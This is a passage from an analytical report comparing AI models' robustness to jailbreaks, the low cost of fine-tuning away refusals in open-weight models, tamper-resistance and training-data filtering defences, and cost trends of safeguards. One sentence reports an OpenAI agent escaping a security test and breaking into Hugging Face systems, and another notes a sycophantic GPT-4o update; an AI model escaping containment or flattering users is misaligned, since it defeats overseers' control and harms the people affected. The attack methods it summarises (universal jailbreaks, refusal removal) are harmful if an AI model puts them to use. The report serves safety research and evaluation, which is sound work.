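| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 13% | 86% |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 87% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22% | 93% |

Gemma's low jailbreak rate in conversations may partly reflect its size. With only about a billion parameters, it may have trouble following a long conversation or giving a detailed harmful answer. Comparing gpt-oss-20b with Qwen3-32B is more useful because they are closer in size. Conversational jailbreaks succeeded against gpt-oss-20b 40% of the time, which is still a high rate but less than half the rate for Qwen3-32B, so training alone can make a large difference.

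### Closed models that do worse

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are both closed models, and FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for each at low prices. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, nor for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that robustness depends on a company's lasting practices rather than luck with one model.

Grok changed unevenly between versions. When Timm and colleagues tried the candidates that an expert had designed, they found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. F5 also ranked Grok 4.5 last on security in August, although it was the most capable model that xAI, its developer, had ever had on the board. (xAI is now SpaceX's AI division.)

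Grok 4.5 may still have biology jailbreaks despite the zero for biology, because FAR.AI's automatic grader missed 33% of successful attacks in that domain, a larger share than in any other. The improvement is probably real, since FAR.AI used the same grader for both versions. A safeguard aimed only at biology would explain the pattern, though Timm and colleagues don't identify the cause.

xAI's own tests had looked much better. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), that model answered at most 2% of harmful requests when the testers added a jailbreak. Without a jailbreak, it answered 5% to 7%. Those jailbreaks therefore made Grok 4.1 less likely to answer, so they were probably too weak or too familiar to show how it would do against a competent attacker. A developer that relies on a test like this could easily underestimate how much work it has left.

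Closed models still differed in robustness in November 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a 5.7% chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons from Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and a 1.4% chance for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 44% chance of at least one success against Gemini and 13% against GPT.

### Effort and incentives

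The UK AI Security Institute thinks differences in robustness between recent models usually come from how much effort and money companies have put into building and testing defences. Companies also choose which of their models get the strongest defences. Davies, who works at the Institute, also attributes the improvements to engineering investment rather than to the models' greater intelligence.

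The Institute has tested safeguards with the leading companies, so it has seen more of this work than outsiders have. But companies don't publish what they spend on safeguards, so nobody outside them can plot robustness against spending as the Institute plotted it against capability. Some publish little about the safeguards themselves. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* complains that Google DeepMind's report on one model contained almost no information about them. Without spending figures, it is easy to reason in a circle by taking a model's poor robustness as proof that its developer made little effort.

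Still, developers have good reasons to underinvest in safeguards. A company pays for them and loses customers if the safeguards block too many harmless requests or delay a launch, while most of the harm from misuse falls on other people. Safeguards also benefit society less when attackers can switch models, as Oathout and colleagues argue in warning against excessive refusals. A company whose competitors' models are easy to jailbreak may conclude that strong safeguards would drive away customers without stopping many attackers.

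Some AI companies leave safety to whoever uses their models. Chang and colleagues quote Meta's statement that developers are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case", and think this approach helps explain Llama's results.

The developers' public commitments also differ. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published policies for handling severe risks. The list omits DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, but it includes xAI and Google DeepMind, so publishing a policy is not enough to make a model robust.

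### What copying leaves out

A developer can match a leading model's abilities without reproducing the classifiers around it. Most of the protection in Anthropic's system came from its classifiers rather than from safety training. If that system is typical, a model that catches up in capability could still lack most of the leading model's protection.

That probably explains much of the gap in CAISI's tests, where only the American models had classifiers. It can't explain the large differences among the eight open-weight models Cisco tested, which all ran without outside safeguards. It also doesn't explain why companies that host their own models, such as DeepSeek and xAI, don't add better classifiers.

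Distillation, which trains a student model on a stronger teacher model's answers, could also transfer skills without refusals. A developer that wants a model that programs well will mostly ask the teacher about programming, and will probably discard any refusals as failed answers. The student would learn how to write exploits or plan experiments, but see few examples of when to decline.

None of the tests above isolates this effect. Researchers could measure it by training two student models on the same teacher's answers, including refusals for only one, and attacking both. Ordinary refusals are cheap to add, and the DeepSeek results suggest that their absence is at most part of the problem, since V4-Pro refused every direct request and failed only when the attacker disguised or reframed it.

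### Different rules about what to refuse

Some of the apparent gaps in robustness are differences in policy. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes training the model to refuse requests that show a clear intent to break the law, without unnecessarily refusing sensitive or controversial ones. A model trained this way could answer a technical question with no stated purpose, which a stricter policy might require it to refuse.

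This explains little of FAR.AI's result for Grok 4.5. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to succeed on 54 of the 72 requests in a domain, and only 36 of the 72 were technical questions without a stated purpose. Even if Grok answered all 36, the jailbreak would still have to work on at least 18 plainly malicious requests. Grok 4.5 also consistently refused most of the technical questions when no jailbreak was used, so its own rules seemed to cover them.

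Policy matters much more for security work. GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious cyber requests but helped with every exploit task, which could be a deliberate choice to serve security researchers. Anthropic made the opposite choice with Fable 5.

A permissive model can help defenders. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face analysed the attack, hosted models refused to process the malicious code, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, according to F5 Labs. A test that counted only refusals would have given GLM-5.2 a lower score for processing such code, even though Hugging Face needed it to do so.

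### Is weak security a choice?

FAR.AI argues that developers could fix all the weaknesses it found with methods that are already public. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states, "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." If that is right, followers could reach a decent level of robustness at fairly low cost and are choosing not to.

The argument rests on FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet Version 1.0, a model has to withstand a set of well-known jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination, so that no known or easily found version reliably gets usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. The techniques can form more than 100 million different jailbreaks, so a developer can't pass by blocking a list of known prompts. Timm and colleagues recommend five measures:

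- monitoring the model's private reasoning for signs that it is about to comply
- reading its internal activations with probes or similar classifiers
- filtering inputs and outputs separately, with filters that can decode common disguises and take earlier messages into account
- training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's
- testing combinations of jailbreaks, and not only one at a time

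The argument that this is a choice is strongest for old attacks. DeepSeek could have tried the public V3.2 jailbreak on V4-Pro in minutes, and training against it or filtering it on DeepSeek's own service would have taken little research. The running cost of a defense can also be low, as Anthropic's probe-based system shows.

Grok's later versions also suggest that a company can catch up quickly. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 in mid-July 2026. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* reports that Grok 4.6 then got the best result of any model on a biosecurity test that rewards both refusing disguised hazards and completing routine research. LatchBio attributes this mainly to the model itself rather than to input classifiers, and found the version then in service much better than earlier versions of Grok 4.6. xAI says no other system scored above 50% on both parts of the test.

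Grok 4.7 followed in September, about ten weeks after FAR.AI's test. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the release as including safety upgrades. The model later reached third place for security on F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, where Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max was sixth. FAR.AI had sent its full findings to the companies before publishing them, so xAI may have trained against some of the same attacks. xAI hasn't published what the work cost. But moving from the bottom of a ranking to near the top in a few months fits FAR.AI's view better than the view that followers lack the necessary knowledge.

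FAR.AI's claim that developers can meet the standard "simply" by adopting published defences is less convincing, because its own report attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A later developer can avoid some of the pioneers' mistakes, but it still has to collect training data, set its rules and hire people to attack the result. Knowing about a defence evidently doesn't ensure that it works across every subject and attack. Google DeepMind published research on cheap probes and put probes into production, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly in FAR.AI's test.

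The standard is also undemanding. It leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and it sets no limit on false refusals, so a developer could meet it by blocking a lot of legitimate work. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores models on both answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones, which makes overblocking less attractive.

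So FAR.AI is probably right about hosted models and common attacks. A company with the money to train a near-frontier model could afford these defences, and the recent Groks suggest it could have them working within months. Matching Fable 5's resistance to experts would take much more labour, and no follower has shown how much.

The claim is harder to apply to open-weight models, which FAR.AI left out of its leaderboard. Three of FAR.AI's five recommendations are for safeguards that run alongside the model: reasoning monitors, probes and filters. DeepSeek could add these to its own service, but someone who downloads V4-Pro would get only the protection trained into the weights.

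## Can refusals survive once the weights are public?

Users can remove trained-in refusals with a little further training and very little money. Some developers have tried to make models resist this, but other researchers have undone even the best attempts within several hundred training steps. Leaving dangerous facts out of the training data has worked better. Filtering the data takes less than 1% of training compute, and in the best-known experiment the models still resisted after 10,000 steps of further training, though later work disputes how much that shows. But a model can use facts it never learned if the user puts them in the prompt, and hacking skill seems too closely tied to ordinary programming to filter out.

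### What the developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running a model can easily disable the filters its developer released with it. Anthropic's 2025 system would have lost most of its protection this way.

The developer also can't withdraw a flawed model once its weights are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't replace the copies people have downloaded of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded over 3 million times a month. The UK AI Security Institute warned that the growing security skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier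 US models by a wide margin*.

An attacker with a private copy of the model can try as many attacks as they like without risking a ban. The safeguards also have to withstand new attacks for as long as the model is worth using. The UK AI Security Institute broke open-weight models about as fast as poorly defended closed models, and much faster than well-defended ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that open weights may even make closed models less secure, since attackers can study open models to find flaws in similar closed ones.

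### The price of undoing refusals

A few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse, and removing refusals is about as easy. Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves its knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to change the response back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who described fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

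Researchers often measure the effort in training steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and adjusts its weights. Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps consistently undo refusal training. The same is true of unlearning, which tries to erase specific knowledge from a finished model. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), some of the best unlearning methods failed after training on as few as ten examples unrelated to the erased subject.

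Such an attack costs very little. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. In one of the longest published attacks, O'Brien and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters for about 10,000 steps. This took 17 hours on two graphics processors, or about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for each processor. At that rate, several hundred steps would cost a few dollars. The attack used 305 million tokens of text, compared with 550 billion for the model's original training, so it took roughly 1/1,800 as much compute.

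Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to pay even that, because others have already published thousands of modified versions. This sharing also weakens any protection a model's size might give. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs about 1,400 gigabytes of memory even in a compressed format, far more than any home computer has. But only one group has to rent servers to modify it, and everyone else can download the result.

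Nobody seems to have repeated the same attack on successive generations of models, so we can't calculate a yearly rate of change to compare with the falling cost of capability. In independent tests, the best methods have raised the number of training steps an attacker needs from dozens to hundreds. This makes models about ten times more resistant to tampering but adds little to the dollar cost of an attack. As O'Brien and colleagues argue, anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run a few thousand.

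### OpenAI's worst-case test

If users can remove refusals this cheaply, refusal tests are a poor measure of how dangerous an open-weight model is. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers run rigorous tests with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues know of only one exception among frontier open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which reduced refusals to nearly 0% while preserving its general abilities. They then trained it further on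 biology and on hacking challenges.

A test of the released model can be very misleading. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the extra training it scored higher than human experts.

Even so, the altered model did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 on one of four internal biology tests and worse on the other three. The two scored about the same on outside tests. The extra training barely improved its hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

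OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the altered gpt-oss was also below that threshold.

Refusals therefore played no part in OpenAI's case for releasing the model. The case depended on what the model couldn't do even with refusals removed, and that argument gets weaker with every generation. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace, and that safe releases would then probably need new methods. They acknowledged that they may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because their training sets were small and the tools they gave the model were simple.

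### Training a model to resist retraining

One possible new method is to train the model so that later fine-tuning fails. The developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, checks how much harmful ability comes back, and adjusts the original weights so that less of it does. In simplified notation, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

harmless loss(θ) − λ × average over attacks A of harmful loss(A(θ))

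Here A(θ) is the model after a simulated attack. The harmless loss is low when the model does well on ordinary tasks, and the harmful loss is high when it does badly on dangerous ones. λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for resistance.

Training a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks can take a lot of compute, since each adjustment may require a simulated fine-tuning run. If a simulated attack has 50 steps, one step of defence takes roughly as much compute as 50 steps of ordinary training. The simulated attacks are also shorter and less varied than real ones. Casper and colleagues note that each method of this kind has trained against only a narrow class of attacks, as adversarial training against jailbreaks does.

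In August 2024, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* presented what it described as the first tamper-resistance method to withstand rigorous testing. The method was designed to protect both refusals and restrictions on weapons knowledge, and the paper called progress on the problem "tractable". The method did much worse in two independent evaluations cited by O'Brien and colleagues. It resisted fine-tuning poorly, and the models treated with it wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their own comparison because it took a lot of compute and was delicate to run.

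The same thing has happened to other defences. Their developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but Casper and colleagues know of no method that withstood more than several hundred steps in independent tests. The methods that last longest tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Tests from 2026 are no more encouraging. *TamperBench* (2026) tested defences of this kind against a common set of attacks and found the defences largely unsuccessful. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, raised the attack success rate against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96% without fine-tuning, using simpler attacks that were already well known.

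Some defences fail even when no one attacks them. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes dangerous material. The defence quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a company that adapts a protected model to its own documents could remove the protection by accident.

### Leaving the knowledge out

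O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep the model from learning dangerous material by filtering its training documents in two stages. The first stage passes any document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, which includes words such as "pathogen". About 8% of documents fail this check and go to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which selects the ones to remove.

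The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, including one on unfiltered data. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. They tested the models on questions about subjects related to biological weapons, such as virology and genetic engineering. These questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge and aren't harmful themselves.

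The filtered models scored no better than chance when judging each possible answer separately, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also withstood the 17-hour attack described above, which used text on the subjects the filter had removed.

| Safeguard | Further training it withstood |
|---|---|
| Refusal training and unlearning | Dozens of steps at most |
| Tamper-resistant training, tested by others | Several hundred steps at most |
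| Filtered training data, tested by its developers | About 10,000 steps |

Filtering the training text with the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the compute used to train a model. That share should fall for larger models, because the compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text rather than the size of the model. For a model ten times as large trained on the same text, it would be below 0.1%.

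Filtering probably added more than 1% to the cost of renting processors. The full filtering run used 80 graphics processors for about a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours. If the processors ran at 40% of their top speed during training, training one model took about 16,000 processor-hours, so filtering added about 18%. Better software could presumably bring that figure much closer to 1%.

A developer also has to get the filter right before training starts. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run, when the only fix may be to start again. A company that builds on somebody else's open-weight model can't filter the data it was originally trained on.

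For an attacker, the hardest part may be finding the right text. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection of biology documents. Creating that collection and its companion datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000, and they think someone starting from nothing might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and hire experts. That is hundreds of times the $100 or so for computing. (As with modified models, though, one person could collect the text and share it.)

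### Open book, closed book

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked each one with and without a passage that contained the answer. With the passage, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the passage, so it complemented the filter. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

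How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues note that if the information is easy to look up, the attacker could find it without the model, so the model adds little. A model that lacks knowledge of a field might also be worse at searching it. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suggest that the same could be true of models, though they know of no direct test on large ones. If so, filtering would still help against a novice who doesn't know what to search for, but much less against someone who already has the right papers and wants the model to explain them.

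### Does ignorance last?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that lacking knowledge and being slow to learn it are different things. A very simple model shows why. Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and always gives θ as its answer. The right answer, y, is either +1 or −1, and the model starts at θ = 0, so it contains no information about y. With the loss ½(θ − y)² and a step size of 1, the first training step gives

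new θ = θ − (θ − y) = y

The model goes from having no information about the answer to answering correctly in one step, so removing information can't by itself guarantee that an attacker will need many steps to restore it.

The researchers then retested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. Rewriting a model's weights can make it learn faster or slower without changing any of its outputs. This takes little compute and no extra data. They applied the change to the filtered model and fine-tuned both versions for 293 steps on biology questions.

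| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with rewritten weights | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance, but their data don't quite support that. The filter's advantage disappeared on the training questions, where a model can do well by memorising answers. On new questions, the rewritten model still scored six points below the unfiltered one, which suggests that it lacked some of the knowledge. With only three runs of each, that gap could also be chance.

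The researchers also made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. This shows how much learning speed depends on the way the weights are written, but slowing the model isn't a usable defence because an attacker could speed it up again.

The retest is a good reason not to treat 10,000 steps as a guarantee. An attacker who prepares the model first may need far fewer, and O'Brien and colleagues had warned that other attacks would probably work better than theirs. The retest stopped after 293 steps, so it doesn't show whether the rewritten model would ever catch up fully.

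### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents from training data discards harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so as a stand-in they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

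After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents instead had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on medical exam questions and lost only a little of their biology knowledge.

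An attacker can fine-tune on medical text alone instead of repeating the original training, so the factor of 7,000 doesn't measure how much work an attacker has to do. Fully restoring the knowledge took 13 times as much text as it did for a model that had gone through unlearning. Document filtering raised the amount only 1.5-fold, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures, so it's hard to say which gives the better estimate.

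The gap in medical knowledge between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. But larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning to recover that knowledge, as a share of their original training compute. If both trends continue, a filtered frontier model would have very little knowledge of the missing subject, and an attacker could restore it with an even smaller fraction of the original training compute.

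Filtering training data doesn't have to make refusals worse. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused twice as many of them as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. It probably learned to separate familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

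The closest thing to a test of filtering on a large model is gpt-oss, and the result was disappointing. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability but hadn't had its biology data cut in this way. However, halving a dataset is much milder than removing it, and a model can learn a fact from the half that remains. The result suggests that partial filtering does little, but it doesn't show what strict filtering would do at that size.

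### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering on a far more capable model, targeting hacking rather than biology. Its Kimi blog describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, as Kimi K3 with much more training. During that training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

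Moonshot compared the results on an internal test. In each test, a model gets the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel and a hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to build a working exploit. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
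| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training still raised Kimi K3's score by about 48 points, compared with about 57 without filtering, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement.

Moonshot's modest goal was to avoid advancing what freely available models can do. By its own count it succeeded, because the cuts took K3.1 Pro from about five points above DeepSeek's open model to about five points below. But K3.1 Pro still solves four in five of these tasks, which makes it capable at hacking, and its predecessor attempted offensive operations without a jailbreak. The scores are also for the model as released, so they don't show how much of the lost skill a user could restore by fine-tuning.

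This was a weaker test of filtering than *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot started from a finished model that could already solve a third of the tasks and filtered only the later training data. A developer that removed security material from the beginning might do better, but it would face the same difficulty with what the model learns from ordinary code.

### Facts and skills

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents. If a laboratory procedure appears in a few hundred papers and a filter removes them all, the model has nowhere else to learn it.

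A model's general tendencies don't depend on particular documents in this way. Removing toxic text from the training data doesn't reliably prevent toxic answers. In two earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, it sometimes made models easier to jailbreak after safety training, perhaps because a model has to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it. Willingness to help with a harmful request is also a tendency, so filtering the training data can't replace refusals. It can only reduce the harmful information the model can provide once the refusals are gone.

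Even for scientific knowledge, the filter may have to be broad. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering gives lasting protection when it removes an entire field, but not when it removes only a niche topic. A model can probably learn much of a niche topic from related material. A broad filter also takes the same knowledge from doctors and vaccine researchers. The operator of a hosted model could give trusted users a database of the missing material, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, but the developer of an open-weight model can't control who uses the model.

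Hacking is harder to filter than biology because it draws on the same understanding of code as ordinary programming. Fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require seeing how the program can go wrong. K3.1 Pro's results fit this explanation. After the cuts, it scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, and kept most of its new hacking skill. Casper and colleagues still list separating offensive from defensive security skills as an open problem.

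Better reasoning could eventually weaken the case for filtering biology out of training data as well. Models can sometimes infer facts that no single training document contains, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering. The experiments in which filtering worked best used models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, less than 1/400 of Kimi K3's total.

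## How do the two rates compare in the same units?

In 2025 the cost of running one company's classifiers fell faster than the cost of capability, by about 29-fold a year compared with five- to tenfold. This running cost is the only part of the defender's cost with usable figures for two dates. A developer also has to repair its safeguards as attackers find ways around them, and the total cost of repairs can grow even while each defence gets cheaper. Whether robustness as a whole is getting cheaper depends on how fast attackers' costs and repair costs are falling, and there are no good measurements of either.

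### Five costs side by side

As yearly factors, the five costs compare as follows:

| Cost | Period | Target | Yearly fall | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Models up to late 2025 | Same level on a combined capability scale | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | Fairly low |
| Price of running a model | April 2024 to November 2025 | Same test score | 5- to 10-fold | Moderate |
| Running classifiers | January 2025 to January 2026 | No easier for paid testers to get help with weapons | 29-fold | Good for that year at Anthropic, low as a trend |
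| Attackers' expert hours | Two models released six months apart, 2024–25 | Universal jailbreak for biology | None (hours rose 42-fold between the models) | Low |
| Undoing refusals | No dated series | Model no longer refuses | Unknown | High that it is cheap, none on the rate |

The calculations are short:

- **Training compute:** e^(0.297 / 0.168) = e^1.77, or about 6.
- **Running a model:** a five- to tenfold fall corresponds to a yearly slope of −1.6 to −2.3 in the logarithm of the price, since e^1.6 is about 5 and e^2.3 is about 10.
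- **Classifiers:** (100 / 3.5)^(1/1) is about 29.
- **Expert hours:** 7 hours is 420 minutes, and 420 / 10 = 42. Annualising a half-year change means squaring it, which gives a meaningless 1,760-fold rise.
- **Undoing refusals:** there is nothing to calculate, because nobody seems to have run the same attack on models from different years.

Undoing refusals was already so cheap that its price could not fall much further. Canale cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed the guardrails of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

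### Capability estimates from 2 to 60

The sixfold figure for training compute is in the middle of a wide range of estimates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or only about 1.9-fold a year.

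Their largest training runs used 10^19 operations, about a two-millionth of the estimate for GPT-4. Davidson points out that many techniques save more compute at larger scales, so 1.9 is probably too low for models near the frontier. Public training recipes may also have been worse than the ones companies kept private.

At the other end, the forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the rate could be as high as 60-fold a year. A commenter objects that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Matching an inefficient model with an efficient one produces a very steep fall in the compute needed. But the commenter accepts that such falls happen, and a newcomer that only wants to match an existing model would benefit from them.

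All these estimates may also be out of date. OpenAI has published a measure of how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, or seven times as fast. These rates show how quickly OpenAI's best models improved, not how much less compute was needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so the acceleration may only reflect more spending on the newer models. If better methods caused much of it, the cost of capability is now falling faster than the table suggests.

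A 29-fold fall in classifier costs beats most of these estimates, but not the 60-fold one.

### A percentage is not a price

Developers often report the cost of classifiers as a percentage of the cost of running the model. That percentage can stay the same while the dollar cost falls substantially.

Suppose a service spends $1,000 a day on answering requests and $237 on classifiers, matching the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's 2025 system. A year later, equally good models and the classifiers both cost a seventh as much to run. The service now pays $143 for answers and $34 for classifiers. Its overhead is still 23.7%, but protection has become cheaper as fast as capability has. If the percentage falls, protection is getting cheaper faster than capability.

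Anthropic's overhead fell about 24-fold, from 23.7% to roughly 1%. Multiplying this by a sevenfold fall in the price of running a model, to get 168-fold, would count some progress twice. Classifiers are language models too, and some of the fall in overhead came from better small models and more efficient software, which also made ordinary answers cheaper. The 29-fold figure avoids this problem because it compares the compute that the old and new classifiers used.

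A classifier's percentage overhead also depends on the price of the model it protects. In the UK AI Security Institute's price comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per security task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A classifier that added 1% to the Opus bill would cost 12.5 cents per task, which would add about 45% to the DeepSeek bill. A developer with a cheaper model therefore needs a proportionally cheaper classifier to get the same percentage overhead. These figures are only a rough illustration, since Anthropic measured its 1% on a different model and kind of traffic.

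### One company and two dates

Anthropic's two systems give only one rate of change, and the next year's could be very different. The largest saving came from the probe and can't be repeated. If the following year's only saving were the threefold one from an updated classifier and better software, the cost of classifiers would be falling more slowly than the cost of capability.

How much compute is saved also depends on whether the attacks are recorded or new. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that, on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, a probe backed by a Haiku-sized classifier could be more robust than the classifier alone while using a hundredth of the compute. Anthropic's final system, which faced live testers, used about a fourteenth as much compute as running the same classifier on everything (3.5 versus 50, on a scale where the 2025 design uses 100). The final system probably had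 to send more traffic to the classifier than the recorded attacks alone would have required.

The expert-hours figure has a worse problem, because the two models may have come from different companies. Davies reports that the latest models from different providers took his team anywhere from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak, a tenfold spread among models available at the same time. If the two companies in the UK AI Security Institute's comparison differed by that much, only about a fourfold rise could be attributed to the passage of time.

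Even a rise measured on one company's models wouldn't give the defender's cost, because neither model's safeguard budget is public. With a 42-fold rise, each hour of resistance became about four times cheaper if the second model's safeguards cost 10 times as much as the first's, but more than twice as expensive if they cost 100 times as much.

### Building a defence and keeping it working

A defence that stopped last year's attacks can get cheaper every year and still fail to stop new ones. To keep a model robust, a developer pays once to build the defence and then keeps paying to run and repair it.

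FAR.AI's results suggest that repeatedly repairing safeguards makes a large difference. Timm and colleagues report that the safeguards they tested on Claude and GPT models in July 2026 were much harder to break than the early versions Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in mid-2025.

A small model shows how the two kinds of cost can move in opposite directions:

bill in year t = K / g^t + U × (a / r)^t

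Building and running the defence costs *K* in the first year and gets *g* times cheaper each year. Repairs cost *U* in the first year. Finding a new jailbreak gets *a* times cheaper each year, and repairing one gets *r* times cheaper. Attackers spend the same total every year, so when jailbreaks become three times cheaper to find, attackers find three times as many, and each needs its own repair.

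All the inputs below are assumptions. K is $10 million, U is $2 million, g is 6 (to match the fall in training compute) and a is 3. The last three columns differ only in r.

| Year | Building and running | Total, repairs 1.5 times cheaper a year | Total, repairs 3 times cheaper a year | Total, repairs 6 times cheaper a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0m | $12.0m | $12.0m | $12.0m |
| 1 | $1.7m | $5.7m | $3.7m | $2.7m |
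| 2 | $0.3m | $8.3m | $2.3m | $0.8m |
| 3 | Under $0.1m | $16.0m | $2.0m | $0.3m |

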